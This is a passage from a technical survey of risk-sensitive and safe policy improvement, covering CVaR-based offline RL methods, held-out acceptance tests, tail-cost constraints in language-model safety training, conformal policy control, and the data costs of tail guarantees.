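Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address critic errors by training several critics and planning for a return distribution worse than any of them predicts. They take the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation among the critics, then consider every distribution with these values whose quantiles are close enough to those of the most pessimistic critic. This set widens as the critics disagree more. The actor maximizes the worst tail value in the set, and a second loss term penalizes the squared distance between the actor's action and the logged action.

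A formula gives the worst case directly. When the critics disagree enough that the limit on distance no longer matters, the worst possible CVaR is

mean − √((1−α)/α) · standard deviation.

This subtracts three standard deviations at α = 0.1 and about 4.4 at α = 0.05, so it has the same flaw as other variance penalties. At α = 0.05, D scores 1.6 and the baseline scores 2.4, even though D first-order dominates the baseline.

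Moghimi and Ku address a different problem, the iterated rule. Their actor-critic maximizes a spectral measure of the whole episode's return, such as a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. It alternates between computing a concave utility function h from the current policy's return distribution and training the policy to maximize the expected h of the total return. The state includes the reward so far and the accumulated discount. For CVaR, h rises linearly up to the current α-quantile and is flat above it.

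With exact calculations, no round can lower the spectral measure M. The expected value of h plus a constant equals M(π) for the current policy π and is at most M(π′) for any other policy π′. A policy with a higher expected h than π therefore also has a higher M, so starting from β would guarantee improvement over β. Offline, however, the learner has only the critic's estimates of the return distribution and the expected h. Moghimi and Ku prove convergence for the online version in finite problems.

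One offline version imitates logged actions but gives exponentially more weight to those the critic rates higher. The other has a deterministic actor and penalizes its distance from logged actions.

### Mean and CVaR on benchmarks

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested O-RAAC on simulated robots with random penalties for risky movement. The half-cheetah robot, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. The "medium" data came from a partly trained controller and the "expert" data from a fully trained one. Each cell of the table gives the mean return followed by the 10% CVaR over episodes.

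| Data | Behavior policy | O-RAAC trained on 10% CVaR | O-RAAC trained on 25% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 344 / 9 | 331 / 214 | 317 / 252 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 727 / 100 | 1,180 / 595 | 1,185 / 695 |
| Walker, medium | 727 / −56 | 1,282 / 751 | 1,257 / 497 |
| Walker, expert | 1,894 / 1,028 | 2,006 / 1,172 | 1,758 / 670 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,068 / 674 | 1,482 / 1,416 | 1,337 / 1,108 |
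| Hopper, expert | 1,211 / 827 | 1,385 / 980 | 1,304 / 730 |

Training to optimize the 10% CVaR improved that measure on all six datasets and usually raised the mean return as well. Training to optimize the 25% CVaR lowered the 10% CVaR below the behavior policy's on the walker and hopper expert data. On the hopper data the mean return still rose, so a test of the mean would not have detected the drop in the 10% CVaR.

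Staying close to the data did not prevent poor returns either. On the walker expert data, the imitation network alone had a mean of 1,217 and a CVaR of 345, compared with 1,894 and 1,028 for the policy it imitated. Keeping the behavior policy means running that policy itself, because a learned copy may be much worse.

Ma and colleagues found that training on CVaR can produce a worse CVaR than training on the mean. On medium walker data, CODAC had a mean of 1,121 and a 10% CVaR of 902 when trained on CVaR, compared with 1,537 and 1,159 when trained on the mean. They suggest that noisier CVaR estimates made training unstable. CVaR training worked much better on a navigation task with a risky shortcut, where it gave a mean of −6.1 and a CVaR of −14.7, compared with −7.7 and −49.9 for the agent that had collected the data. O-RAAC's CVaR on the same task was −64.1, worse than that agent's.

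Results also vary between papers. O-RAAC's 10% CVaR on medium hopper data was 1,416 in its original paper but 768 in the comparison by Ma and colleagues.

Yoo and Woo compared more recent methods on currency and stock trading and on a simulated drone flying through obstacles in wind. The table gives the mean return followed by the 50% CVaR, which is the average return over the worse half of episodes. The second column gives results for a similar learner that uses the critics' estimates directly instead of the worst case.

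| Task | Yoo and Woo's method | Without the worst case | CODAC | O-RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trading | 2,538 / 557 | 2,103 / 454 | 1,577 / 250 | 302 / −100 |
| Stock trading | 75 / 31 | 80 / 31 | 38 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Drone | 431 / 291 | 412 / 266 | 44 / −426 | 92 / −88 |

Planning for the worst case improved both the mean and CVaR in currency trading and drone flight, but the currency trading results varied widely across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 173 around the CVaR of 557. In stock trading, it lowered the average return somewhat and barely changed CVaR. The table doesn't include the behavior policy, so we can't tell from it whether any of these policies would have been a safe replacement.

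In a simulated trading task, Moghimi and Ku optimized the 20% CVaR using logged data that included expert behavior. Their deterministic method had about the same 20% CVaR as CODAC but a higher mean return. With data from random trading, both of their offline methods outperformed CODAC and O-RAAC.

### Adding an acceptance test

An algorithm that maximizes CVaR doesn't guarantee that the new policy's CVaR is no worse than the behavior policy's. It returns a policy even when the log is too short to support any change, and its average result over a few training runs doesn't show whether the one policy a clinic is about to deploy is safe. The acceptance test described earlier can provide this guarantee for any of these algorithms. The clinic splits the log by patient, uses one part to train the policy and choose all its settings, and tests the policy on the rest. It also needs the policy's action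 probabilities to reweight the test episodes.

Choosing every setting from the log alone is stricter than common research practice. Ma and colleagues chose CODAC's penalty by running policies in the simulator, but a clinic can't choose a penalty by trying policies on patients.

Deterministic actors are hard to test. If doses are continuous, the log almost never contains the exact dose the actor would choose, so nearly every episode has a weight of zero. The clinic could round doses to a few standard levels or add random variation to the actor's choice, but either way it must test and deploy the modified policy. O-RAAC's actions are random, but its imitation network has no simple formula for their probabilities. The weighted-imitation version of Moghimi and Ku's method is easier to test because its actor outputs explicit probabilities. These also depend on the reward accumulated so far, which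 can be computed from the log.

Episode length is a harder problem. The walker and hopper tasks last up to 500 steps. If β chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy always picks one of them, the average squared importance weight doubles with every decision, so no realistic log would be large enough for a test over 500 decisions.

The clinic can instead propose a mixture that follows the new policy with probability κ at each decision and β otherwise. The average squared weight per decision is then 1 + κ² instead of 2. With κ = 0.05, the average squared weight over 500 decisions is about 3.5, which is feasible for a log of ordinary size. But the certificate covers only the mixture. If the new policy is dangerous only when a patient receives its dose fifty times in a row, the mixture will almost never reveal the danger.

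## Tail limits and acceptance tests in language-model training and live deployment

The developer of a language model can run a candidate on thousands of prompts before any user sees it, so estimating its results doesn't require importance weights, as it would for a clinic that has only a log. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one response.

The developer has no direct measurement of harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network learns to score responses in line with those preferences. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains two such networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It then tunes the language model to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold. The reference is usually the model before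 this step, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. Higher costs are worse, so the bad tail is now the upper one.

### Dominance over a reference model's costs

Chittepu and colleagues, whose total of quantile improvements came up earlier, use that total as a training constraint in Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let Q_π(u) be the new model's cost at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the least harmful response to 1 for the most harmful, and let Q_ref(u) be the same for the reference model. RAD maximizes average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference, subject to

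G = ∫₀¹ w(u) · max(Q_ref(u) − Q_π(u), 0) du ≥ κ.

The weights w(u) integrate to 1, as in a spectral risk measure, and putting them all on the worst tenth of ranks targets CVaR.

With equal weights, each round of training works as follows:

1. Sample responses from both models, score them with the cost model and compute N cost quantiles for each model.
2. Pair the two sets of quantiles so that the average of max(reference cost − new cost, 0) is as small as possible. This is an optimal-transport problem, and its minimum equals G.
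3. Calculate how G changes as each of the new model's quantiles moves, and convert this into a bonus for each response.
4. Make responses with a high reward plus bonus more likely, and increase the weight on the bonus while G is below κ.

Sorting both sets solves step 2 exactly, but the solution can jump when two costs swap ranks. RAD therefore adds an entropy term that splits each cost among several partners, so the solution changes smoothly. Sinkhorn iterations compute it by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the pairing matrix. Other weightings multiply each quantile's contribution to the bonus by its weight.

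Let H be the weighted total of the deteriorations, computed like G but with Q_π(u) − Q_ref(u) inside the maximum. The link to spectral risk measures is that G − H equals the reference's weighted average cost minus the new model's. If the new model dominates the reference, H is zero and the new model's weighted average cost is lower by at least κ.

But the constraint does not include H, so a model can pass without dominating the reference, as policy B did earlier. Suppose the reference's three cost quantiles are −5, 5 and 20, and the new model's are −25, −10 and 60. The improvements are 20, 15 and 0, so G is 11.7 and the model passes a threshold of 10, although both the mean and the worst cost have risen. With CVaR weights this model would fail, but other models that worsen the tail could still pass. Suppose the worst tenth of responses all cost 20 under the reference, while in the new model's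 worst tenth half cost 0 and half cost 60. The weighted G is 10, so the new model passes even though the CVaR of cost rises from 20 to 30.

The training signal has the same gap. Ignoring the smoothing, a response earns a bonus for each quantile where its cost does not exceed the quantile and the new model already beats the reference. In the three-quantile example, responses with costs of 60 and 600 both earn nothing. Chittepu and colleagues say that H typically approaches zero as training converges, but they report results only for the difference G − H. Constraining H to be near zero would express dominance more directly.

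The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with κ = 10 and seven weightings, each trained three times. The cost threshold for Safe RLHF was −10, since the SFT model's mean cost was about 0. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model classed as safe, the reduction in weighted cost relative to Safe RLHF (in arbitrary units that differ between rows), and the results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. Comparisons not shown in the table were ties.

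| RAD weights | Safe responses | Reduction in weighted cost | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38% / 40% |
| 90% quantile | 88% | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 29% / 25% |
| Linear | 94% | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34% / 29% |
| Wang | 96% | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 25% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28% / 20% |

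The last four weightings rise gradually toward the most harmful ranks. The SFT model's share of safe responses was 55%, so every version of RAD improved greatly on its reference. Safe RLHF's share was 93%, and RAD's advantage over it is much less consistent. CVaR weights clearly lowered the tail cost, but they raised the average cost and produced responses that the reward model scored as less helpful. The equal, Wang, power and exponential weightings roughly matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness. On HarmBench, only the power and exponential weightings led by margins that look large relative to the variation between training runs.

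RAD compares the new model with a reference model over the whole cost distribution, or over the part the weights select. It has no held-out test and no stated probability of failure. It also pools the costs from all prompts, so a model could dominate the reference overall while becoming more harmful on one subject.

### A held-out test of the mean cost

An earlier method has the test that RAD lacks. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduce HC-RLHF, which keeps some prompts out of training, as in the data-splitting tests for average return. It trains one candidate, generates a response to each held-out prompt and scores the m responses. The candidate passes if

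average cost + t · s/√m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, t is the 1−δ quantile of Student's t-distribution and τ is a threshold set by the user. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the existing model. During training, the candidate has to satisfy a stricter version of the same condition, which makes it more likely to pass.

The test compares the mean cost with the fixed threshold τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method does not return a model whose mean cost exceeds τ. As before, the t-test makes this guarantee only approximate, but Hoeffding's inequality makes it exact if the costs are bounded.

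As with the insulin candidate, a limit on the mean barely constrains the tail. A model whose responses have a cost of −6 in 99% of cases and 94 in the other 1% has a mean cost of −5, and with 4,000 held-out prompts it would easily pass at τ = 0.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful. Adding a constant to every cost would fit these comparisons equally well, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Comparing the model's costs with those of a reference model avoids this problem, because the constant shifts both equally.

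In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, which is statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Every candidate was safe and passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. A second experiment used 4,000 held-out prompts and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but Chittepu and colleagues ran each setting only once. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

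RAD addresses the whole distribution without a finite-sample certificate, and HC-RLHF certifies only the mean. A developer could get both a certificate and coverage of the whole distribution by training with RAD and then applying the earlier acceptance test to costs. The new and reference models can both answer held-out prompts, so the DKW inequality applies to each without importance weights. With one response per model to each of 4,000 prompts and a total error rate of 0.1, each one-sided band has a half-width of 0.019. If the new model exceeded each cost level no more often than the reference in this sample, the test would certify that its probability of exceeding any given cost is at most 3.9 percentage points above the reference's. A million prompts would reduce this to about 0.24 points. Certifying CVaR would also require a maximum cost, which a learned score doesn't have unless the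 developer caps it.

Any such certificate covers only the cost model's scores, so it excludes any harm the cost model misses. It also relies on future prompts resembling the held-out ones, and users trying to provoke harmful responses can easily break that assumption.

### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Some consequences appear only in use, such as whether a proposed protein can be made in the laboratory. A developer then has to decide how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one before there is much evidence about it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set this limit using data from the trusted policy. Their method (CPC) takes a safe policy π₀, an optimized policy π₁ and a cap b, and gives each action a probability proportional to

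min( π₁(a|x), b · π₀(a|x) ),

where x is the prompt or other context. A very small b reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one reproduces the optimized policy.

The table shows an example with three possible actions. Only C can violate the safety rule, and it does so 30% of the time.

| Action | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Cap of 2 | Cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
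| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Violation rate | 1.5% | 18% | 6% | 10% |

If the user tolerates violations in 10% of cases, the best cap is 4. CPC has to find it without knowing how often C violates the rule. It tries caps in increasing order. For each one, it computes the importance weight of every logged action under the capped policy and checks whether

( Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max · B ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ) ≤ τ.

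Here wᵢ and ℓᵢ are the weight and loss of logged action i, τ is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss and w_max is the largest weight the next action could have. The extra terms give that next action the largest possible loss. CPC stops at the first cap that fails and uses the one before it, so a lucky estimate at a larger cap can't change the choice. If even the smallest cap fails, CPC keeps the safe policy.

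The extra terms matter more when there is little data. If 100 logged actions have an average weight of 1, B is 1 and w_max is 10, the extra terms contribute 10/110, or about 9%, even if no violations were observed. With 1,000 actions, they contribute about 1%.

The capped policy needs no retraining. The system can draw an action from the optimized policy, keep it with probability min(1, b·π₀/π₁), and otherwise draw again. With a cap of b = 4, it keeps every A and B but only a third of the Cs, or 60% of all draws in total. Changing b lets the same two policies serve users with different tolerances.

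CPC guarantees that the expected loss is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one data point changes. With τ = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The proof requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

This expectation also averages over the data used to choose the cap, so it would allow a violation rate of 5% for half of all possible logs and 15% for the other half, averaging 10%. The two-layer guarantee described earlier would instead limit how often the rate exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds on average and that stronger ones need more assumptions or more conservative bounds.

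CPC's limit is a fixed tolerance, although the method uses a safe reference policy to supply data and serve as a fallback. The theorem assumes that the safe policy's expected loss is already within the tolerance. A policy worse than the safe one can still pass, as both caps in the example show.

The choice of loss gives CPC some control over the tail. If the loss is 1 when the return is at or below x and 0 otherwise, the guarantee limits the return's CDF at x. If the loss is the shortfall below a target η, a mean shortfall of at most τ implies a CVaR of at least η − τ/α at level α. Both limits hold only on average over logs, and only for a single x or η that the user chooses in advance.

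Prinster and colleagues tested CPC on two kinds of task. In the first, a model chose which examples to learn from in three regression datasets, and some examples were off limits. CPC kept the violation rate at the 20% target while reducing prediction error, sometimes below the error without any limit. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic imitation of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. CPC held it near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a high tolerance would not make sense where a failure harms a patient, but it does where a failure only wastes one evaluation.

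A third experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related method that sets a confidence threshold for keeping individual claims in an answer. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. The method did not change the policy that generated the answers, so this experiment is not evidence about CPC itself.

### Tail limits during online training

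Online learners run each new policy to collect data, so people or equipment are exposed to every intermediate version. SteinGate, by Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, checks the costs of recent episodes before each update. The user specifies an acceptable cost distribution, including the share of episodes that may reach the cost limit. SteinGate measures how far the observed costs deviate from this distribution and computes

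U = risk under the acceptable distribution + λ · deviation.

If U is within a fixed budget, the next update raises reward; otherwise, it only lowers cost. The deviation counts excess violations and missing zero-cost episodes. For costs in between, it uses a kernelized Stein discrepancy, which compares samples with a specified density without estimating the density that produced them.

SteinGate makes its comparison with a distribution the user specifies, not with the returns of a reference policy. It also treats every cost above the limit as equal to the limit. With a limit of 25, episodes with costs of 26 and 2,600 count the same, so the method controls how often violations occur but not how severe they are.

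On a simulated navigation task, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes in the last fifth of training stayed within the limit, with an average return of 9.8 in those episodes. A method that models extreme costs directly kept 98.8% of its episodes within the limit, but its return was only 3.7. A standard method that limits the average cost had a return of 19.2, but only 26% of its episodes stayed within the limit.

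Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the risk within the budget with high probability if λ is large enough and the policy changes little. The practical algorithm departs from this by replacing U with the batch's average risk when that average is low and the batch contains almost no violations. The navigation task had 16 episodes per batch, and 16 episodes without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to 17%.

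Absolute Policy Optimization, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, has no fixed budget. It compares each policy with the one before it, using the score

mean return − k · variance.

Each update maximizes a lower bound on the new policy's score, and this bound equals the true score at the current policy. In theory the score therefore never falls, so a learner that starts from the behavior policy never scores below it. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a return at or below the score is at most 1/(1 + k²·variance).

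But a higher score doesn't guarantee a better tail. With k = 1, the baseline from the earlier table scores 6.16. A policy that returns 0 in 1% of episodes and 10 in the rest scores 8.91, even though the baseline returns 4 in its worst 1% of episodes. For larger k, a policy that dominates the baseline can score lower and be rejected, a flaw shared by all variance penalties.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 62 Atari games. It had the best average worst-case reward at the end of training in 27 games, compared with 20 for PPO, the strongest competitor. It was also best on nine of 12 robot tasks. The tested version replaces several worst-case terms in the bound with averages or tuned constants, so the proof that the score never falls does not apply to it.

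## What the stronger guarantee costs

Requiring that the tail of the return distribution, as well as the mean, be no worse than the behavior policy's has three drawbacks. The test needs more data, it keeps the behavior policy more often, and the policies that pass may have a lower average return than some that fail. The size of each drawback depends on the level α, on how far the candidate departs from the behavior policy, and, perhaps more than one would expect, on how good the behavior policy already is.

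### The price in data

If Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, an error of at most ε in the CDF changes the mean by at most Δε, because the mean equals the highest possible return minus the area under the CDF. For CVaR the bound is Δε/α, because the CVaR formula divides the expected shortfall by α. At α = 0.05, this is 20 times as wide as the bound for the mean. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes 400 times as many episodes.

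The table uses the DKW inequality at 95% confidence, with returns between 0 and 10. "On-policy" episodes come from the policy under evaluation.

| On-policy episodes | CDF error | Error in mean | Error in 5% CVaR | Error in 5% CVaR if the 5% quantile is 4 | Logged episodes of similar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.43 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 117,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.17 million |
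| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.043 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 11.7 million |

With 1,000 episodes, the general bound on CVaR covers most of the possible range. The bound in the fifth column is narrower because it uses the shape of the band. In the worst distribution in the band, a probability ε is moved from just below the 5% quantile to the lowest possible return, so the lower bound on CVaR falls by at most ε/α times the difference between those two returns. Chandak and colleagues take this construction from a 2019 paper by Thomas and Learned-Miller.

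Later work has changed the form of that bound more than its width. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls it state of the art and recovers it as a special case of a more general result. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) presents its own version mainly as easier to interpret. That paper also bounds CVaR from samples of a different variable, such as the output of a simpler model, when the two CDFs differ by at most a known amount. That difference is also divided by α, so a simulator whose CDF is off by 0.01 can misstate the 5% CVaR by a fifth of the range.

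The last column includes the extra data needed for importance weighting. If episodes have 50 independent decisions and the average squared weight is 1.1 per decision, the log must be about 117 (1.1⁵⁰) times as long as an on-policy sample. This factor also applies when testing the mean, so the tail guarantee multiplies a data requirement that may already be too large to meet.

### How much of the factor 1/α is avoidable

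CVaR at level α depends on the worst fraction α of episodes, which is about αn episodes in a sample of n. For large on-policy samples, the error therefore shrinks like 1/√(αn) rather than 1/(α√n), which at α = 0.05 means 20 times the data instead of 400. The standard error of the empirical CVaR is at most about √((1−α)/(αn)) times the distance from the α-quantile to the lowest possible return. In the table's example with a 5% quantile of 4 and 10,000 episodes, that gives an approximate 95% error of 0.34, compared with 1.1 from the band.

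Bounds made for CVaR alone achieve much of this gain. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) credits Brown (2007) and Wang and Gao (2010) with moving α inside the square root for bounded variables. The paper's own inequality, stated for costs, also replaces the full range under the root with the CVaR, which tightens the bound when even the worst costs are small.

Brown's two inequalities are not equally tight, and they are easy to confuse. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) found that an earlier paper had applied the version for losses to returns. That paper's upper bound on CVaR therefore grew like 1/√α instead of 1/α, and its theorem contradicted a known lower bound. The asymmetry helps in safe policy improvement because the test requires a lower bound on the CVaR of the candidate, whose data are scarce, and the lower bound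 is the tighter one. The test uses the looser upper bound for the baseline, where every logged episode counts at full weight. Neither inequality covers importance-weighted returns without further work.

Is there a floor that no estimator can beat? Huang and colleagues state one. Once the log is long enough, every estimator of CVaR has a worst-case expected error of at least a constant times

(Δ/α) · √(E[ρ²]/n),

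where ρ is the importance weight of an episode. This matches the error of reweighting, so it appears to settle that 1/α is unavoidable. The proof has a gap for small α, however. It compares two environments in which a good outcome and a bad one differ in probability by δ, and it bounds their KL divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart, by 4δ². When the rarer outcome has probability α, the divergence is about δ²/(2α(1−α)), which exceeds 4δ² for α below roughly 0.15. With equal weights, the repaired argument gives Δ/√(αn) for small α, in line with what the empirical CVaR achieves.

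Uneven weights can bring the factor back up to 1/α. Suppose nearly all of a candidate's bad episodes involve a drug that current practice gives to one patient in 2,000. A log of 10,000 patients has about five records of that drug, and the rest add little to the estimate of the tail. So for small α the factor lies between 1/√α and 1/α, depending on whether the candidate's bad outcomes come from actions that are common or rare in the log.

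The same pattern holds for learning a policy. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) prove that when an online learner chooses one of A actions in each of K episodes, its unavoidable total loss in CVaR grows like √(AK/α). They also give an algorithm that attains this rate. For sequences of decisions, their algorithm matches the corresponding minimum only under a continuity assumption. Without that assumption, its bound grows with 1/α rather than 1/√α.

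All this is consistent with the abstract of Wan and colleagues, which reports "no additional statistical cost" for a broad class of risk measures that includes CVaR. That claim concerns only the rate at which their bound shrinks as n grows. The bound also has a multiplier L, which is Δ for the mean but Δ/α for CVaR. At α = 0.05, a clinic using their guarantee would need 400 times as many patients for CVaR as for the mean to guarantee the same shortfall, ignoring logarithms. The unchanged rate is a real result, but it is of little help in deciding whether a log of 5,000 patients is enough.

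### Abstention on the same log

The tests differ in how much data they need to accept a candidate that is better on every measure they check. Policy C from the earlier examples returns 6 with probability 0.2 and 9 otherwise, while the baseline returns 4 with probability 0.1 and 8 otherwise. Suppose both estimated CDFs equal the true ones, and each policy has its own on-policy sample and a one-sided DKW band with error rate 0.025.

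| Requirement at ζ = 0 | Widest band that certifies C | Episodes from each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.053 | 650 |
| 10% CVaR | 0.020 | 4,600 |
| 5% CVaR | 0.017 | 6,600 |
| 1% CVaR | 0.0033 | 166,000 |

With 2,000 episodes from each policy, the mean test accepts C, but all three CVaR tests keep the baseline. The jump between 5% and 1% occurs because the band for C allows a small probability of a return of 0, which makes up a larger share of the 1% tail than of the 5% tail.

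The best-known experiment on observed abstention rates is the insulin study in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017). It used a metabolic simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal trials for testing treatments of type 1 diabetes. A standard formula computes each injection from the patient's glucose and meal size, with two parameters that a doctor has to tune. The doctor proposes a range for each parameter, and the log records one random setting from those ranges per day. The algorithm considers 27 narrower ranges. It returns one only if, at an error rate of 5%, the expected penalty for low glucose is no worse than under the doctor's range, and otherwise it abstains.

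The algorithm sometimes found an acceptable range with one month of data, often with about 100 to 150 days, and almost always with around 180. A comparison learner without the constraint changed the treatment every time, and with short logs it often made low glucose more common, even though its reward penalized lows. With about 75 days of data, at least 95% of its choices avoided this. Thomas and colleagues consider the extra data needed for the guarantee, 100 to 150 days instead of 75, a relatively minor drawback. In 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never returned a range that increased the penalty for lows.

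Several features made the guarantee easier to obtain, though. The constraint was on an expected value, not a tail. The penalty grows with the square of the distance below the threshold, so deep lows count heavily, but enough mild improvement can still offset them. The test was an approximate t-test, and the algorithm reduced noise by using a second simulator setting that resembled the patient. All the results concern one simulated adult.

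The randomization also helped. Each narrower range covers a quarter of the doctor's, so a day's importance weight is either 4 or 0, and it does not multiply from meal to meal. After 180 days, about 45 days fall within any given candidate range. That is enough to compare averages, but the worst 5% of them is only about two days. A DKW band gives no information about the 5% CVaR until its half-width falls below 0.05, because until then the band allows the entire worst 5% to sit at the lowest possible return. With the error rate divided among 28 bounds, as in the experiment, this takes about 1,270 days within the candidate range, or 14 years of daily records. Testing a single candidate chosen in advance would take about eight years. A sharper CVaR bound would shorten the wait, but no bound can be very informative with only two days in the worst 5%.

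No published study seems to have directly compared mean and tail constraints on equal data and reported abstention rates for both. The closest evidence comes from Chandak and colleagues, who found that their CVaR bounds tightened more slowly than their bounds on the median.

### Average return given up

If we knew every return distribution exactly, the loss in the five-policy example would be small. The table gives the best candidate each criterion allows, first when the distributions are known and then when a band test with ζ = 0 has to certify the candidate from a log of any finite length.

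| Criterion | Best allowed, distributions known | Best that a test can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | B, 9.5 | B, 9.5 |
| 10% quantile | B, 9.5 | B, 9.5 |
| 10% CVaR | B, 9.5 | B, 9.5 |
| 5% CVaR | D, 9.4 | C, 8.4 |
| Second-order dominance | D, 9.4 | Baseline, 7.6 |
| First-order dominance | D, 9.4 | Baseline, 7.6 |

Moving from the mean to first-order dominance lowers average return by 0.1 when the distributions are known. Having to prove the improvement lowers the return far more. D fails because its tail only ties with the baseline's. C clearly improves the 5% CVaR, but its 20% CVaR only equals the baseline's, so it also fails a test of second-order dominance at every level. These numbers are specific to five invented policies, but ties in the tail should be common in practice, because a new policy often doesn't change the circumstances that cause the worst episodes.

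Two experiments described earlier showed larger losses. Training CODAC on CVaR instead of the mean reduced its average return by 27% on one dataset, and SteinGate's return was about half that of a method that constrained only the average cost.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), which examines when a learner can control the tail of the cost distribution without giving up the task. Simulated robots earn reward for a task and separately incur a cost for each unsafe step, with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy is tail-safe if its ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 average no more than 25. The paper's own learner, OQ-SAC, penalizes the upper tail of predicted cost. SAC-Lagrangian penalizes average cost, with a weight that rises while the average is over budget. Each cell gives the mean return, then the average cost of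 the worst tenth of episodes.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 |
| Walker | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 |

In the first four tasks, the robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC brought the worst tenth within budget in every training run except one of the five on the walker, and its average return ranged from 25% below SAC-Lagrangian's to 27% above it. These averages are rough because most cover only three runs, and SAC-Lagrangian's return on the half-cheetah had a standard deviation of 2,757.

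The tail penalty may contribute little to tail safety. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on average cost and left the rest of OQ-SAC unchanged, the hopper stayed tail-safe on every run and its mean return rose from 877 to 1,246. Setting SAC-Lagrangian's average-cost target below the real budget also produced tail-safe policies on the half-cheetah and hopper, in single runs. This is the easiest remedy available, but it is crude, and the return on the half-cheetah was 1,693.

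### When the tail resists control

No method met the tail budget on any of the other four tasks, in which the robot navigates among many hazards. On a related task, PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming compared 17 training settings. One had no constraint, and the rest came from four families of methods, including one that includes the remaining safety budget in the robot's state. As the constraints tightened, return fell toward zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had a safety cost above about 130.

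Their explanation is that a policy's tail is controllable when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On the half-cheetah, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1 only 7% of its episodes were within budget, and on PointGoal2 its safe episodes earned almost no reward. A high share of safe episodes doesn't guarantee a controlled tail, though. With two hazards on PointGoal1, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth had an average cost of 116.

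It is unclear how much of this is due to the tasks and how much to the learners. All the successes are in running and all the failures in navigation, so any difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. The tail cost mostly rose when Tetteh and Fleming increased the number of hazards from one to 16, but they used one training run per setting, and none of the resulting policies was tail-safe. A policy with a return near zero and a tail cost of 200 also suggests poor training more than a hard trade-off, because a robot that stayed still would earn about as much, probably with a far lower tail cost.

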